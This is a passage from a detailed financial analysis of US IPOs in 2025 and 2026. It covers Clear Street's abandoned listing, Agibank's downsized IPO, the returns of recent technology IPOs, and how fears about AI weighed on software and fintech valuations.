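Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 268 million outstanding shares before the cut and 257 million after it. The difference is almost exactly the 10.8 million shares that Clear Street no longer planned to issue. Options and similar rights would have added nearly 50 million. *Clear Street launches IPO roadshow after strong revenue growth* (Jakubowski, 2026) gives a valuation of "more than $12.7 billion", which matches the fully diluted value at $40, the bottom of the original range.

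The $12 billion valuation from January's private round is harder to convert to a price per share. If it counted fully diluted shares, it works out at about $41 each, roughly the bottom of the original IPO range. On that basis, a price of $27 would have left the January investors with a paper loss of about a third within weeks.

### Why investors refused

Smith (2026), in *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers*, put volatile markets first among the causes. Half of the year's IPOs were trading below their offer prices, so investors had little fear of missing out. Smith then cited the pressure from AI on technology and financial technology shares, followed by Clear Street's weak fourth quarter and its lack of an obvious listed peer.

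The AI selloff was too small to explain all of Clear Street's price cut. The big listed brokers lost 7% to 8% on 10 February. An 8% markdown would have lowered the midpoint of Clear Street's price range from $42 to a little under $39, but the company cut it to $27. That leaves about $12 of the $15 reduction unexplained.

That comparison probably understates the effect of AI, since frightened investors demand an extra discount on a stock with no trading record. Some recently listed financial technology companies also fell further than the brokers. In the week to 13 February, Figure Technology Solutions lost 14.5% and the payments company Klarna 11.7%, by Smith's figures. But even a 14.5% fall would have left Clear Street's midpoint at about $36.

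It is also unclear how AI would hurt this business. The product that set off the fall in brokers' shares did tax planning for financial advisers. Clear Street lends to hedge funds and clears their trades, which takes capital, licenses and clearing house memberships that a chatbot cannot supply. Smith described a more plausible risk, that competitors use AI "to close the gap". An older broker with plenty of capital and outdated systems might use AI to rebuild them cheaply. Clear Street would still have a business, but investors would have much less reason to value it above other brokers.

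Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX told Bhandari and Arámburo that the decline in crypto had affected the offering alongside the AI selloff. Clear Street had underwritten share sales for crypto treasury companies, which raise money from investors to buy and hold cryptocurrency. Its clients included Strategy, the best-known of them. When crypto prices fall, such companies find it harder to sell new stock, and their underwriters earn fewer fees. The link is plausible, but it is hard to say how much it mattered without knowing how much of Clear Street's revenue came from these deals. Shares in the crypto exchange Bullish rose 15.6% in the week of the postponement, which is slight evidence that crypto was not what finally stopped the offering.

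Clear Street estimated its 2025 revenue at $1.04 billion to $1.06 billion. Subtracting the first nine months leaves $256 million to $276 million for the fourth quarter, close to the average of $261 million in the first three. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was about $162 million, so year-over-year growth had slowed from 160% to between 59% and 71%.

Clear Street priced its shares on the assumption that it would grow much more. It expected net income of $220 million to $236 million for 2025. At $42 a share, investors would have paid about 49 times that profit, and at $27 about 30 times.

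The starting valuation looks like the largest cause. Investors objected to it before the cut (see also Chmiel, 2026, *Prime Broker Pulls IPO After 40% Valuation Cut*), and other companies' shares fell too little to explain a 36% reduction. Investors were also still buying new stocks. SOLV Energy, which builds power plants, went public that week and rose 29.4%, helped by demand for electricity from AI data centers. AGI had to shrink its offering that week but completed the sale.

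Still, whether a valuation is too high depends partly on the market. Baillie Gifford and SBI had accepted a $12 billion valuation in January. The AI selloff probably made a difficult sale impossible by scaring off buyers just as Clear Street was asking to be valued as a technology company.

### What deregistration means

By the evening of 12 February, Clear Street had some of the legal duties of a public company without having sold a share. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Terminating SEC Reporting Obligations in Abandoned IPOs* explains that a company must publish annual and quarterly reports once the SEC declares its registration statement effective. Registering a class of stock for trading on an exchange brings further duties, such as disclosing directors' dealings in the shares. Abandoned IPOs rarely reach that stage, because the exchange certifies the stock only just before the sale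 closes, but PortfolioSavvy's *Clear Street Group Inc. SEC EDGAR Filings* includes a certification dated 12 February.

Deregistration removes these duties. Clear Street (2026) described the steps in its announcement, and the filing record gives their dates. The company asked to withdraw the registration statement on 19 February. On 5 March it filed Form 25, which removes a stock from an exchange's list, and on 16 March it filed Form 15, which ends the regular reports.

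A company can end the registration of its stock if it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record, according to Securities Law Blog's *Termination Of Registration Under Section 12 Of The Exchange Act* (2022). Once a registration statement takes effect, the company must normally file reports at least until the end of the financial year. SEC staff let a company that abandons its IPO stop sooner if it has sold no shares and withdrawn the statement, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 12h-3*.

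Clear Street can still go public after deregistration, but it would have to file a new registration statement. Until then, it does not have to publish its accounts.

### Clear Street since March

On 18 May Clear Street said that its chief executive, Ed Tilly, would step down on 1 June and that its founder, Uri Cohen, would take over. Clear Street (2026) described Tilly's departure as a retirement. The company was also cutting more than 50 jobs as it changed course after the abandoned IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street CEO Exits, Firm Cuts Jobs After Scrapped IPO* (2026). Hiring elsewhere more than made up for the cuts, and Clear Street later reported 830 employees, up from 773 at the start of the year.

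Clear Street then borrowed the money it needed. On 1 June Clear Street (2026) completed a $400 million sale of five-year notes that pay 7.85% a year. The rating agency KBRA graded them BBB-, the lowest investment grade, with a positive outlook. The notes raised more than the reduced IPO would have, and the owners did not have to sell stock at $27. But Clear Street must pay $31.4 million a year in interest and eventually repay the notes, whereas equity never has to be repaid and can absorb losses. Lenders accepted a margin over US government bonds about half a percentage point narrower than before, so they evidently did not see the failed IPO as a sign of trouble in the business.

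Clear Street has kept expanding. At the end of July it began offering wealthy and professional clients stakes in companies that had not yet gone public, starting with the data software firm Databricks. In August it extended electronic trading to 27 more markets, and in September it became a clearing member of the London Stock Exchange, according to Simplify's *Clear Street*, a profile on a jobs site. By November it was building its own algorithmic trading system to replace outside suppliers' software, according to a job posting cited by Raman Jones (2026) in *Clear Street building execution platform to replace vendor systems*. Investors had feared in February that software companies' customers would build their own replacements in this way, although Clear Street was writing its own systems long before then.

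Clear Street has not publicly filed for another IPO. The last entry in PortfolioSavvy's list is the Form 15 of 16 March, though a new confidential draft would not appear there.

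## AGI: a Brazilian bank that listed with a smaller offering

AGI Inc, which does business as Agibank, is a Brazilian consumer bank that lends to people against their social security benefits and wages. Its name is unrelated to artificial general intelligence and comes from Agiplan, the firm that Marciano Testa founded in 1999 while a college student. In the week when Clear Street cut its IPO by 65% and then withdrew it, AGI also cut its IPO by 65% but went ahead.

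### The offering

AGI's main product is the payroll-deduction loan. The social security agency or the employer takes each installment out of the borrower's benefit or pay before the borrower receives it. This reduces missed payments, but the bank depends on the agency to register its loans. In September 2025 AGI had 6.4 million active clients and 1,101 small branches that handle no cash or paper, according to Renaissance Capital's *Brazilian consumer bank AGI prices US IPO at $12* (2026). AGI expected a 2025 profit of just over R$1 billion, or about $200 million, and its lending had grown by about 42% in a year.

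AGI set its terms on 29 January and cut them on Tuesday 10 February, hours before pricing.

| | Terms of 29 January | Terms of 10 February | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15 to $18 | $12 to $13 | $12 |
| Shares offered | 43.6 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Proceeds (at the midpoint, then final) | $719 million | $250 million | $240 million |
| Market value | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.92 billion |
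| Part of the company sold | 24% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Source of any overallotment shares | Existing owners | The company | The company |

AGI reduced its offering mostly by selling fewer shares. The number of shares fell by 54%, while the midpoint of the price range fell by 24%. More of Clear Street's reduction came from a lower price.

AGI Inc's *Form F-1* (2026), the equivalent of Form S-1 for foreign companies, shows that in January existing shareholders planned to sell stock alongside the company. By the time AGI set its terms, they were to supply only the overallotment shares, and after the price cut they chose not to sell those either, The Paypers (2026) reported. Testa owned about 70% of the bank, and two investment firms, Vinci Compass and Lumina Capital Management, owned 19% and 4% respectively, according to LatinFinance.

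Lumina's position shows why $12 was unattractive. It had invested R$400 million in late 2024 at a valuation of R$9.3 billion, then about $1.7 billion. IFR's *AGI raises US$240m in downsized float* (2026) puts the IPO valuation at $1.9 billion, but that includes the $240 million new shareholders paid in. Without it, the bank was worth $1.68 billion, or R$8.7 billion at February's exchange rate. If the number of existing shares had not changed since 2024, Lumina would have sold for about 6% less than it paid, after a year in which profits rose by almost a third.

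After the owners pulled out, only the company could provide the overallotment shares, so Agi gave the underwriters the right to buy 3 million new shares. Some reports therefore put the proceeds at $276 million, but the underwriters probably never used the option. The stock has not traded above $12.21, and Stock Analysis' *Agi Inc. (AGBK)* still listed 160.1 million shares in late November, the same number as after the sale of the first 20 million.

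### Who bought, and the first day

The underwriters placed more than 90% of the stock with 25 investors, IFR reported. Those investors took at least 18 million of the 20 million shares, paying an average of more than $8.6 million each. The underwriters favored long-only funds, which buy shares to hold and do not bet on prices falling. With so few buyers, the banks could settle nearly the whole sale in a couple of dozen conversations, and one senior banker told IFR that "you don't cut the price and size unless you have a sure thing". But this leaves very little stock to trade, so a single fund that decides to sell can push the price down a long way.

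NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, reported orders for eight times the shares on offer at the lower price of $12. That figure deserves little weight, because the stock probably wouldn't have opened at $11 if investors had really wanted that many shares at $12.

Reports differ on how far the stock fell on its first day, Wednesday 11 February. IFR reported a fall of 2.3%, while Caproasia's *Brazil Fintech Agibank NYSE IPO Share Price Decreased -10.4% on Day 1* (2026) gives a fall of 10.4%, to $10.75 at the close. IFR evidently measured from the first trade, which was at $11 according to American Banker's *Brazil fintech Agibank scales back IPO before US debut*, while the 10.4% fall is measured from the IPO price of $12.

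### What PicPay did to the price

PicPay, a Brazilian payments company and digital bank controlled by the billionaire Batista family, had listed in New York in late January. It was the first Brazilian company to go public in more than four years. It sold 22.8 million shares at $19, the top of its range, and raised $434 million, according to PYMNTS's *Agibank Cuts IPO Price Following PicPay Plunge*. The stock was flat on its first day, then fell to 20.2% below its offer price by the close on 10 February.

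Almost all of that fall happened during AGI's roadshow, and PicPay was AGI's closest comparable company. Renaissance Capital's *Agibank slashes deal size by 65% ahead of pricing* (2026) attributes the cut to PicPay's poor trading. Reducing the original $16.50 midpoint by PicPay's 20.2% decline gives $13.17, so that decline alone could account for $3.33 of the $4.50 difference between the midpoint and the final price.

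PicPay probably also hurt AGI's offering in a way that this sum leaves out. The funds most likely to buy shares in a Brazilian digital bank had been offered PicPay's two weeks earlier, and those that bought them had lost a fifth of their money.

André Thiollier, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, instead told American Banker that new stocks often fall as early buyers sell, and that investors were cautious about a company that operates only in Brazil. But AGI also operated only in Brazil on 29 January, when its banks thought they could sell the shares for at least $15.

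### The suspensions

AGI also had problems of its own with Brazil's social security agency, the INSS, which suspended the bank twice in 2025. In August, INSS (2025) cited serious violations of its benefit-payment contracts with Agibank and of rules protecting beneficiaries' data. In December, it stopped the bank from registering new payroll-deduction loans. Federal auditors had found more than 1,100 contracts signed after the borrowers had died, along with unauthorized refinancing and suspiciously low interest rates, according to The Rio Times' *Agibank Raises $276M in Bruising U.S. IPO*.

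In early January Bloomberg reported that AGI might have to delay its IPO until it had resolved this, and PYMNTS covered the report in *Agibank May Postpone US IPO After Brazil’s Social Security System Finds Irregularities*. The agency lifted the suspension on 12 January, after AGI agreed to closer oversight and to pay R$1 million (less than $200,000). AGI published its registration statement two days later and set its terms 15 days after that, the minimum wait under SEC rules.

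Investors on the roadshow asked how long a business could last if it relied so heavily on one government agency. Their concern was reasonable, because the agency had suspended AGI twice in a year, the second time stopping its main business, and could do so again.

The suspensions can't by themselves explain why the price changed between 29 January and 10 February, because investors knew about them from the start, but they help to explain why AGI was so cheap. At $12 a share, investors paid less than 10 times its 2025 profit. Even the original midpoint was only about 15 times profit, while Clear Street had asked for 49 times. Investors who pay so little for a bank whose loans are growing by 42% a year presumably doubt that its profits will last. Those doubts would make them less willing to accept the original price after the nearest rival's shares fell by a fifth.

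### How much room is left for AI

NeoFeed reported the cut in the context of the selloff in US software and financial technology shares over the previous two weeks. The timing makes a connection possible, since PicPay began trading just as software shares began their run of losses. Investors who were selling other financial technology stocks may well have sold PicPay too, as it was new, foreign and easy to drop.

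A direct effect is much harder to see. AGI describes its typical customers as older, poorer or less comfortable with technology than those of other banks, and it serves them through physical branches. A competitor would need a banking license, deposits and an agreement with the INSS, none of which a better AI model provides. The fall in brokers' shares after Altruist's announcement came on the day AGI cut its terms, too late to matter much.

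Renaissance Capital, American Banker and Reuters all covered the cut without mentioning AI. In the Reuters article, *Brazilian fintech Agibank raises $240 million in scaled-back US IPO*, Cardoso, Romani and Basil (2026) warned that PicPay's poor trading could stall other Brazilian listings. If the AI selloff caused half of PicPay's decline, which is only a guess, it would account for about $1.70 of the $4.50 that AGI lost, but the true figure could easily be close to zero.

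### The share price since February

| Date in 2026 | Price | Return from offer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February (first close) | $10.75 | −10% |
| 20 February | $11.99 | 0% |
| 2 April | $6.85 | −43% |
| Late November | $5.88 | −51% |
| Early December | $5.56 | −54% |

AGI's stock was back within a cent of its offer price on 20 February (Stock Analysis, *AGI Inc (AGBK)*, 2026). It then lost more than 40% in six weeks, falling to $6.85 on 2 April, according to Equibles' *AGI Inc*. It has since traded as low as $4.43. The early December price comes from Renaissance Capital's *AGI (Agibank)*.

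AGI's lower profits are the most likely reason its shares have stayed so low. The bank earned R$1.05 billion in 2025, an average of about R$262 million a quarter. It made R$186.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and R$200.3 million in the second, according to Quartr's *AGI (AGBK) Q1 2026 earnings summary* and *AGI (AGBK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). MarketBeat reported that the suspensions had reduced new lending at the end of 2025 and contributed to a rise in bad loans to 3.7% of the total. AGI also spent heavily on growth in the second quarter, when it launched a subscription service.

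AGI's revenue in the second quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, its active clients had risen 36% to 7.6 million, and its share of payroll lending to INSS beneficiaries had grown to 9.6%. Profit recovered to R$276 million in the third quarter, although credit risk and funding costs were rising. Even so, investors valued the bank at $942 million in late November, between five and six times its profit over the latest 12 months.

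### A reduced IPO or none

AGI needed the money more than its low price might suggest. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' equity rather than ordinary borrowing, so a bank whose loans are growing this fast must keep adding equity. The $240 million, about R$1.25 billion before fees, was more than a quarter of the R$4.7 billion of equity that AGI had at the end of March. AGI had also abandoned a listing in Brazil in 2018, a volatile election year, and 2026 was another election year. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the company might have cared more about securing a deal than getting the best price.

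That certainty cost $90 million, the difference between selling 20 million shares at $12 and at the original midpoint. Lumina also kept its board seat and its say over how the company is governed, because it had agreed to give up certain rights only if AGI completed a "qualified IPO", and the smaller offering did not meet the definition.

Selling in February has turned out well for the bank. At the early December price, it would have to sell 43 million shares to raise $240 million, almost exactly the number it had first planned to sell for three times as much money. Waiting worked for Liftoff because its profits grew in the meantime, but AGI would have returned to the market in the summer with lower profits than it had in February. The investors who bought the 20 million shares had lost about $129 million by early December if they still held them.

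The banker who spoke to IFR in February warned of "a vicious cycle" and a risk that the company "becomes orphaned", meaning that funds and analysts lose interest in a stock that hardly trades. Much of this has happened. Equibles' *AGBK · AGI Inc · Holdings* lists only 33 large investment managers that reported owning the stock at the end of June, and on a like-for-like basis their holdings had shrunk by 24% in three months. About 660,000 shares traded on an average day around the start of April. On one day in late November, only 160,000 traded, worth less than $1 million.

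Eleven analysts still cover AGI, according to Stock Analysis. Their average rating is "Strong Buy", and their average price target is $10.84, which is below the IPO price. But the site lists recent target cuts from only three firms, Goldman Sachs, Oppenheimer and Susquehanna. All three helped to sell the IPO, so their coverage is weak evidence of wider interest.

In the fall, AGI's board approved a plan to buy back up to 3 million shares. Buying all 3 million at the late November price would cost about $18 million, half of what investors paid for the same number in February. The buyback would also leave even fewer shares available to trade.

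## Technology companies that listed in 2025 and early 2026: how far they fell below their offer prices

On 24 February 2026, three quarters of the technology companies that had listed in the US in 2025 were trading below their offer prices, and the group was down 18% on average. The figures come from Dealogic, a data firm, and cover IPOs of at least $50 million. Corrie Driebusch reported them in the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Low (2026) reproduced in *AI IPO Fever Dreams Spoiled By Persistent Wall Street Selloff*. Liftoff, Clear Street and AGI all had to sell shares to funds that had seen these IPOs lose money.

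Other averages for 2025's technology IPOs run as high as a 36% gain. The individual stocks help to explain why.

| | Offer price | First close | 17 December 2025 | Late February 2026 | Return from offer, late February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (AI data centers) | $40 | $40 | $65 | $89 | +123% |
| Circle (digital dollars) | $31 | $83 | $79 | $62 | +100% |
| Figma (design software) | $33 | $115.50 | $37 | $26 | −21% |
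| SailPoint (security software) | $23 | $22 | $20 | $14 | −39% |
| Netskope (security software) | $19 | $22 | – | $10.60 | −44% |
| Navan (business travel) | $25 | $20 | $13 | $10 | −60% |
| Klarna (installment payments) | $40 | $46 | $29 | $13 | −68% |
| StubHub (ticket resale) | $23.50 | $22 | $14 | below offer | – |

Each December price is the offer price adjusted by the return reported in Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025). The February prices are rounded figures from SaaStr (2026), a website for software founders, except for StubHub, where the Journal reported only that the stock was below its offer price. SaaStr's percentages differ from those here for four companies because it lists the wrong offer prices. For example, it lists Navan's offer price as $14 instead of $25, which makes the loss 27% instead of 60%.

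Chime, a digital bank, opened 59% above its offer price in June 2025. By mid-December it had fallen nearly 43% from that opening trade (Nishant and Saini, *FACTBOX-Hot or not?*, 2025), to about 9% below the offer price. BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for institutions, sold shares at $18 in January 2026 and ended its first week at $14.50 (The Daily Upside, *Crypto Firm BitGo Kicks Off a Massive Year for IPOs*, 2026). The winners included companies outside AI and crypto, such as Hinge Health, which provides physical therapy online and was 28% above its offer price in late February.

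### Why Figma was down both 84% and 32%

In early February, IFR reported that Figma's stock had fallen 84% from its peak and was 32% below its IPO price. The stock had peaked at nearly $143 soon after listing and was now trading at about $22.40.

| Starting point | Early February 2026 ($22.40) | Late February 2026 ($26) | 4 December 2026 ($17.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, about $143 | −84% | −82% | −88% |
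| First close, $115.50 | −81% | −77% | −85% |
| Offer price, $33 | −32% | −21% | −46% |

The last two rows are linked by a simple formula:

1 + return from offer = (1 + first-day return) × (1 + return since the first close)

Figma's first-day close was 3.5 times its offer price. By early February, the stock had fallen to 19.4% of that close, or 0.68 times the offer price (3.5 × 0.194), a loss of 32%. A stock that rises 250% on its first day can then lose 70% of its value and still be above its offer price.

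Renaissance Capital's annual review, published on 18 December 2025, showed Figma 13% above its offer price. On the same day Nishant and Saini, measuring from the first trade, reported for Reuters that the stock was down about 58%. Bullish, a crypto exchange, was up 14% from its offer price and down 53% from its first trade.

The return from the offer price matters most to the company, which sells shares at that price, and to the funds its underwriters contact, which buy at it. Most members of the public can't get shares until trading starts, so the first trade or first close is closer to what they paid. These investors often do poorly, and did so long before the fears about software companies. Of the six largest technology IPOs from Facebook's onward, only the chip designer Arm was above its first close six months after listing, while Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were all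 below theirs (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*). A study by the fund manager Capital Group likewise found that a first-day jump rarely indicates how a stock will do in the long run (Robertson, 2026, *Capital Group*).

### Why the averages disagree

At least five other averages circulated that winter besides Dealogic's 18% loss. S&P Global's *2025 US IPO Performance Starts with a Roar* (2026) reports that 2025's technology IPOs were up 36% at the end of the year. Xiaojing's *The trillion-dollar IPO myth is about to unfold in 2026* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, gives a median loss of 9%. Renaissance Capital published three more figures.

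| Source | IPOs counted | Date | Return from offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital | 44 technology IPOs of 2025 | 17 December 2025 | −7% |
| Renaissance Capital | Those that raised at least $100 million | 17 December 2025 | +2% |
| S&P Global | Technology IPOs of 2025, weighted | End of 2025 | +36% |
| Xiaojing | About 23 technology IPOs of 2025, median | Early January 2026 | −9% |
| Dealogic | Technology IPOs of 2025, at least $50 million | 24 February 2026 | −18% |
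| Smith | IPOs of 2026 in all industries, at least $50 million | 22 February 2026 | +15% |

Smith's 15% gain does not contradict Dealogic's figure from two days later, because the two cover entirely different sets of companies. The companies in Smith's figure had listed in January and February 2026, and many were in industries such as power equipment and healthcare. By late March the average gain for first-quarter IPOs had dropped to 3%, according to Renaissance Capital (2026), though that figure covers only larger offerings.

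The other differences come from the choice of companies, the date and the weighting. Six of the companies in the first table have prices for both December and February, and their simple averages show how much the first two matter:

| | 17 December 2025 | Late February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +24% | +6% |
| The five without CoreWeave | +17% | −18% |

Leaving out one company turns the February gain into a loss. For the remaining five, moving the date by ten weeks does the same. (The match with Dealogic's 18% is a coincidence.)

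Weighting IPOs by size can also turn an average gain into a loss. In February 2025, the year's first ten sizable IPOs were up 9.4% on a simple average but down 5.1% when weighted by the money each raised, according to Renaissance Capital's *Larger 2025 IPOs average a 9.4% return, but there's a catch* (2025). Eight of the ten had risen, but the gas exporter Venture Global, which had raised about $1.8 billion of the $4.3 billion total, was down 34%.

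S&P Global's figure is distorted in the opposite direction. CoreWeave raised $1.5 billion and ended the year up 79%. The IPOs that S&P Global classes as software raised $6.5 billion and gained 26.8%, or about $1.7 billion. Circle, one of them, accounts for roughly $1.6 billion of that gain, based on its mid-December price, so the others together had barely moved.

Sources define "technology" differently. Renaissance Capital classes Circle as technology and Klarna as financials, so its technology average includes one of the year's best performers and leaves out one of the worst. The investment firm Meritech counted only six pure software IPOs in 2025, according to SaaStr's *Meritech's Look at 2025 Exits*. The minimum offering size also affects the average. By S&P Global's figures, IPOs that raised less than $50 million ended 2025 down 18.4%, while those that raised more than $1 billion were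 up 19%.

Analysts disagreed on whether 2025's IPOs as a whole had beaten the stock market. Bloomberg calculated a weighted average gain of 13.9%, below the S&P 500's 16%, according to Traders Union's *Crypto and AI IPOs underperform broader market in 2025* (2026). S&P Global calculated a smaller gain of 10.7%, but this beat the 8.2% return on money put into the S&P 500 on the day each IPO priced. S&P Global's comparison is fairer because nobody could have owned a stock that listed in September for the whole year.

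For a fund deciding whether to buy the next software IPO, the share of companies below their offer price is probably more useful than any of these averages. A stock can lose at most 100% but can gain far more, so one gain like Circle's can offset several losses like Navan's in an average. The fund can't count on its next purchase gaining as much as Circle.

### How much they had lost before the selloff

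The share of technology IPOs trading at or below their offer price changed very little between December and February. About three quarters of those that raised at least $100 million were at or below it on 17 December, six weeks before software shares began their run of losses. Dealogic found the same share on 24 February. The two counts use different size limits, so they are not exactly comparable, but the selloff evidently pushed few additional companies below their offer prices and mostly made existing losses larger.

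Other reports from the period found similar declines. Bloomberg Law's *Lackluster Returns Dampen Outlook for US Firms Waiting on IPOs* (2025) reported that Navan and StubHub had dropped below their offer prices by mid-November. Wolf Street's *IPO Bloodletting after “Pop” in 2025* (2025) reported that 14 of the year's 20 largest IPOs in all industries were below theirs by 26 December. Wolf Street left Figma out of the 20 because it counted only the $412 million that went to the company, and existing shareholders had sold most of the stock in that offering.

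The timing of the losses varied between companies. Navan was $12 a share below its offer price by 17 December and $15 below by late February. Over the same period, Klarna's loss grew from $11 to $27 and SailPoint's from less than $3 to $9. Figma was still above its offer price in December and fell below it in the new year, so it is the clearest case of a stock that went from gain to loss around the time of the selloff.

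Between 17 December and late February, shares in Figma and SailPoint each fell about 30%, Navan about 22% and Klarna 56%, while CoreWeave rose by more than a third. The selloff could have caused at most these losses, since the figures also include the weeks before it began and the effects of any bad news from the companies themselves.

### What each stock fell for

The falls in the security companies' shares are the most consistent with fears about AI. SailPoint's software controls which employees can open which systems, and its shares had held up reasonably well until December. SaaStr reported a concern that AI agents could change how companies buy and use security products. SailPoint lost 10.9% in the week to 20 February, but its chief executive also resigned that month. Netskope, which had no such news, lost 11.4% in the same week.

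Figma's fall reflected both fears about AI and a high IPO valuation. Investors worried that AI would make it easy to build apps and web pages without a designer, which would directly threaten Figma's business. At its IPO, the company's enterprise value was 22 times its annual sales, twice the average for that year's venture-backed technology IPOs. Much of the fall from the peak came in 2025, after Figma forecast slower growth. In February, a strong earnings report that featured its AI tools lifted the stock by 15.8% in a week, so investors were at least open to the argument that AI would help the company.

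Navan's main problem was its price. The stock closed 20% below its offer price on its first day, in October 2025, before the February selloff. Revenue was growing by about 30% a year, but the company was losing about 30 cents for each dollar of revenue. Samantha Liu of the fund manager AllianceBernstein had tried to persuade the bankers on IPOs such as Navan's to keep prices reasonable. Xiaojing quotes her as saying, "People's expectations were completely out of control." StubHub, a ticket marketplace that a legal plug-in was unlikely to hurt, also closed below its offer price on its first day. Xiaojing puts it with Navan among the companies whose losses investors no longer wanted to finance.

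Klarna's shares fell 27.8% in the week to 20 February after what Smith called "another downbeat quarter". SaaStr blamed rising credit costs. Installment lenders like Klarna lose money when more customers fail to repay. The results were enough to explain the fall, though concern about AI may have made investors quicker to sell.

BitGo, a crypto company, listed when Bitcoin had fallen to around $90,000 from about $126,000 in October. Its stock was 19% below its offer price before the software selloff began. Roberts (2026) adds in *Recent crypto IPOs have been a wipeout for most investors* that BitGo sells a service that many larger firms also offer.

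CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, so it gains when AI companies expand. Its shares still fell by more than half from their peak of $187, because in the fall of 2025 investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI data centers would pay off. Three months later, software stocks fell because investors had almost the opposite concern, that AI worked well enough to replace established software. A fund that held both CoreWeave and Figma could therefore have lost money from both concerns.

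### Lock-ups

A stock may also fall because its lock-up ends, which has nothing to do with the company's business. A lock-up bars founders, employees and early investors from selling their shares, usually for 180 days. It protects new shareholders from insiders who would like to sell immediately, and it limits supply while the market settles on a price. When it ends, far more shares may come onto the market than had been trading before.

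Figma sold only about 8% of its shares in the IPO, so roughly 37 million shares could trade while existing holders kept about 425 million. If those holders had sold 5% of their stock, they would have added 21 million shares, more than half the number already trading. The small supply had earlier helped push the price up, because buyers were competing for so few shares.

A share price may not fully allow for the end of a lock-up in advance, even though the date is public, because nobody knows how many holders will sell. Investors who think a new stock is too expensive also have trouble betting against it, because few shares are available to borrow. The number of shares released can be huge. Up to 797.6 million SpaceX shares are due to become free to sell on 8 December 2026, according to Phillips. Some companies release the shares in stages to limit the effect on the price.

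Xiaojing blames Figma's fall in 2025 partly on the release of a large block of restricted shares in September and partly on a forecast of slower growth. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

Lock-ups explain less of what happened in February. A standard 180-day agreement would have kept insiders at Klarna, StubHub and Netskope from selling until March, and those at Navan until late April. SailPoint's lock-up would have ended the previous August. Some buyers may have stayed away in February because they expected insiders to sell in March, but that would have been a minor worry in a week when Klarna fell by more than a quarter.

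### How losses on one IPO hurt the next

Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs* (2026) notes that investors often look at how recent IPOs have performed when deciding what to pay for a new one. This is sensible because past losses are evidence about how banks set prices.

Suppose underwriters think a company is worth $100 a share and offer it at $85, the usual 15% discount. A fund that lost money on its last several IPOs may conclude that companies are worth about 20% less than underwriters estimate. It would then value this company at $80 and, after the same 15% discount, pay only $68. The offer price would have to fall by a fifth through no fault of the company, and its owners may well refuse to sell at that price.

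Recent listings also affect the price of the next IPO, because investors value it against comparable companies and these are often the closest ones available. PicPay's decline, for example, lowered the price of AGI's IPO. Investors can also buy established companies whose shares have fallen, and some fund managers told the Journal that they would rather do that than take a risk on newly listed software firms.

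The effect was visible before the AI selloff. Perk, a business travel company that competes with Navan, had postponed its IPO to 2027 by the start of January, according to Xiaojing. Founders and their backers did not want to accept less than the old valuations, which investors were unwilling to pay. IFR wrote in early February that the poor results of 2025's largest software IPOs would be a warning to any software company hoping to list.

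If enough companies wait to list, the problem can become self-reinforcing. Venture capital funds need IPOs to turn their holdings into cash. PitchBook's *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (2026) warned that poor listings by very large companies could halt other venture-backed IPOs and prolong the cash shortage for the funds and their investors.

The group's returns from the offer price overstate what some of the largest buyers lost, because funds that sold quickly often did well even from stocks that later collapsed. Anyone allotted Figma shares at $33 who sold at the first close more than tripled their money. Investors also judged new companies separately. PayPay, a Japanese payments company, sold shares at $16 in March 2026, less than a month after Klarna's worst week, and was up 32% by 14 March, according to Stock Analysis' *All 2026 IPOs* (2026). The losses of 2025 made investors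 more demanding, but companies that accepted a low enough price could still sell shares.

### The same stocks in late 2026

New stocks as a group recovered in the spring, but several of the 2025 listings did not. Renaissance Capital's index of recently listed companies rose 37% in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as the S&P 500, and the quarter's larger IPOs gained an average of 16% (Renaissance Capital, 2026).

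The crypto companies fared worst. By October, BitGo, Bullish and the trading platform eToro had each lost 55% to 65% since listing, and the exchange Gemini had lost nearly 90%. Roberts thinks underwriters and big investors would have avoided many of these companies if the 2025 market had been more disciplined.

Klarna's shares traded at $15.51 in August, according to InTickers' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR) Stock Analysis*. That was slightly above their February price but 61% below the offer price. The company's third-quarter revenue reached $1.01 billion and its loss shrank, but its profit figures missed forecasts and its outlook disappointed investors, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

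Figma closed at $17.70 on 4 December, about a third lower than in late February, according to Earnings Feed's *FIG* (2026). Its customers have not left it for AI. Jadeja (2026) reported in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* that third-quarter revenue was 43% higher than a year earlier, and that more than 80% of Figma's larger customers were using the credits it sells for AI features. Investors focused on a forecast that growth would slow to about 33%, and on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. Gross margin had dropped from 86% to 82% in a year, probably because running AI models for customers is expensive.

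If so, AI is hurting Figma in a way that few sellers had in mind in February. Customers are staying and spending more, but each dollar they spend brings in less profit. The stock was also still expensive in late November, at 38 times expected earnings, compared with 8 for Adobe, its older and slower-growing rival.

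## What was forecast in February 2026, and how the rest of the year's IPO market turned out

Even as Liftoff, Clear Street and AGI ran into trouble, forecasts for the 2026 IPO market ranged from good to record-breaking, largely because SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list.

### The forecasts

On 6 February, the day after Liftoff postponed its IPO, Goldman Sachs analysts predicted that US IPOs would raise a record $160 billion in 2026, four times the 2025 total, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026). They expected the number of IPOs to double to 120. They also warned that the fall in software shares had exposed the risk of high valuations, as Srivastava, Kalita and Basil (2026) reported for Reuters.

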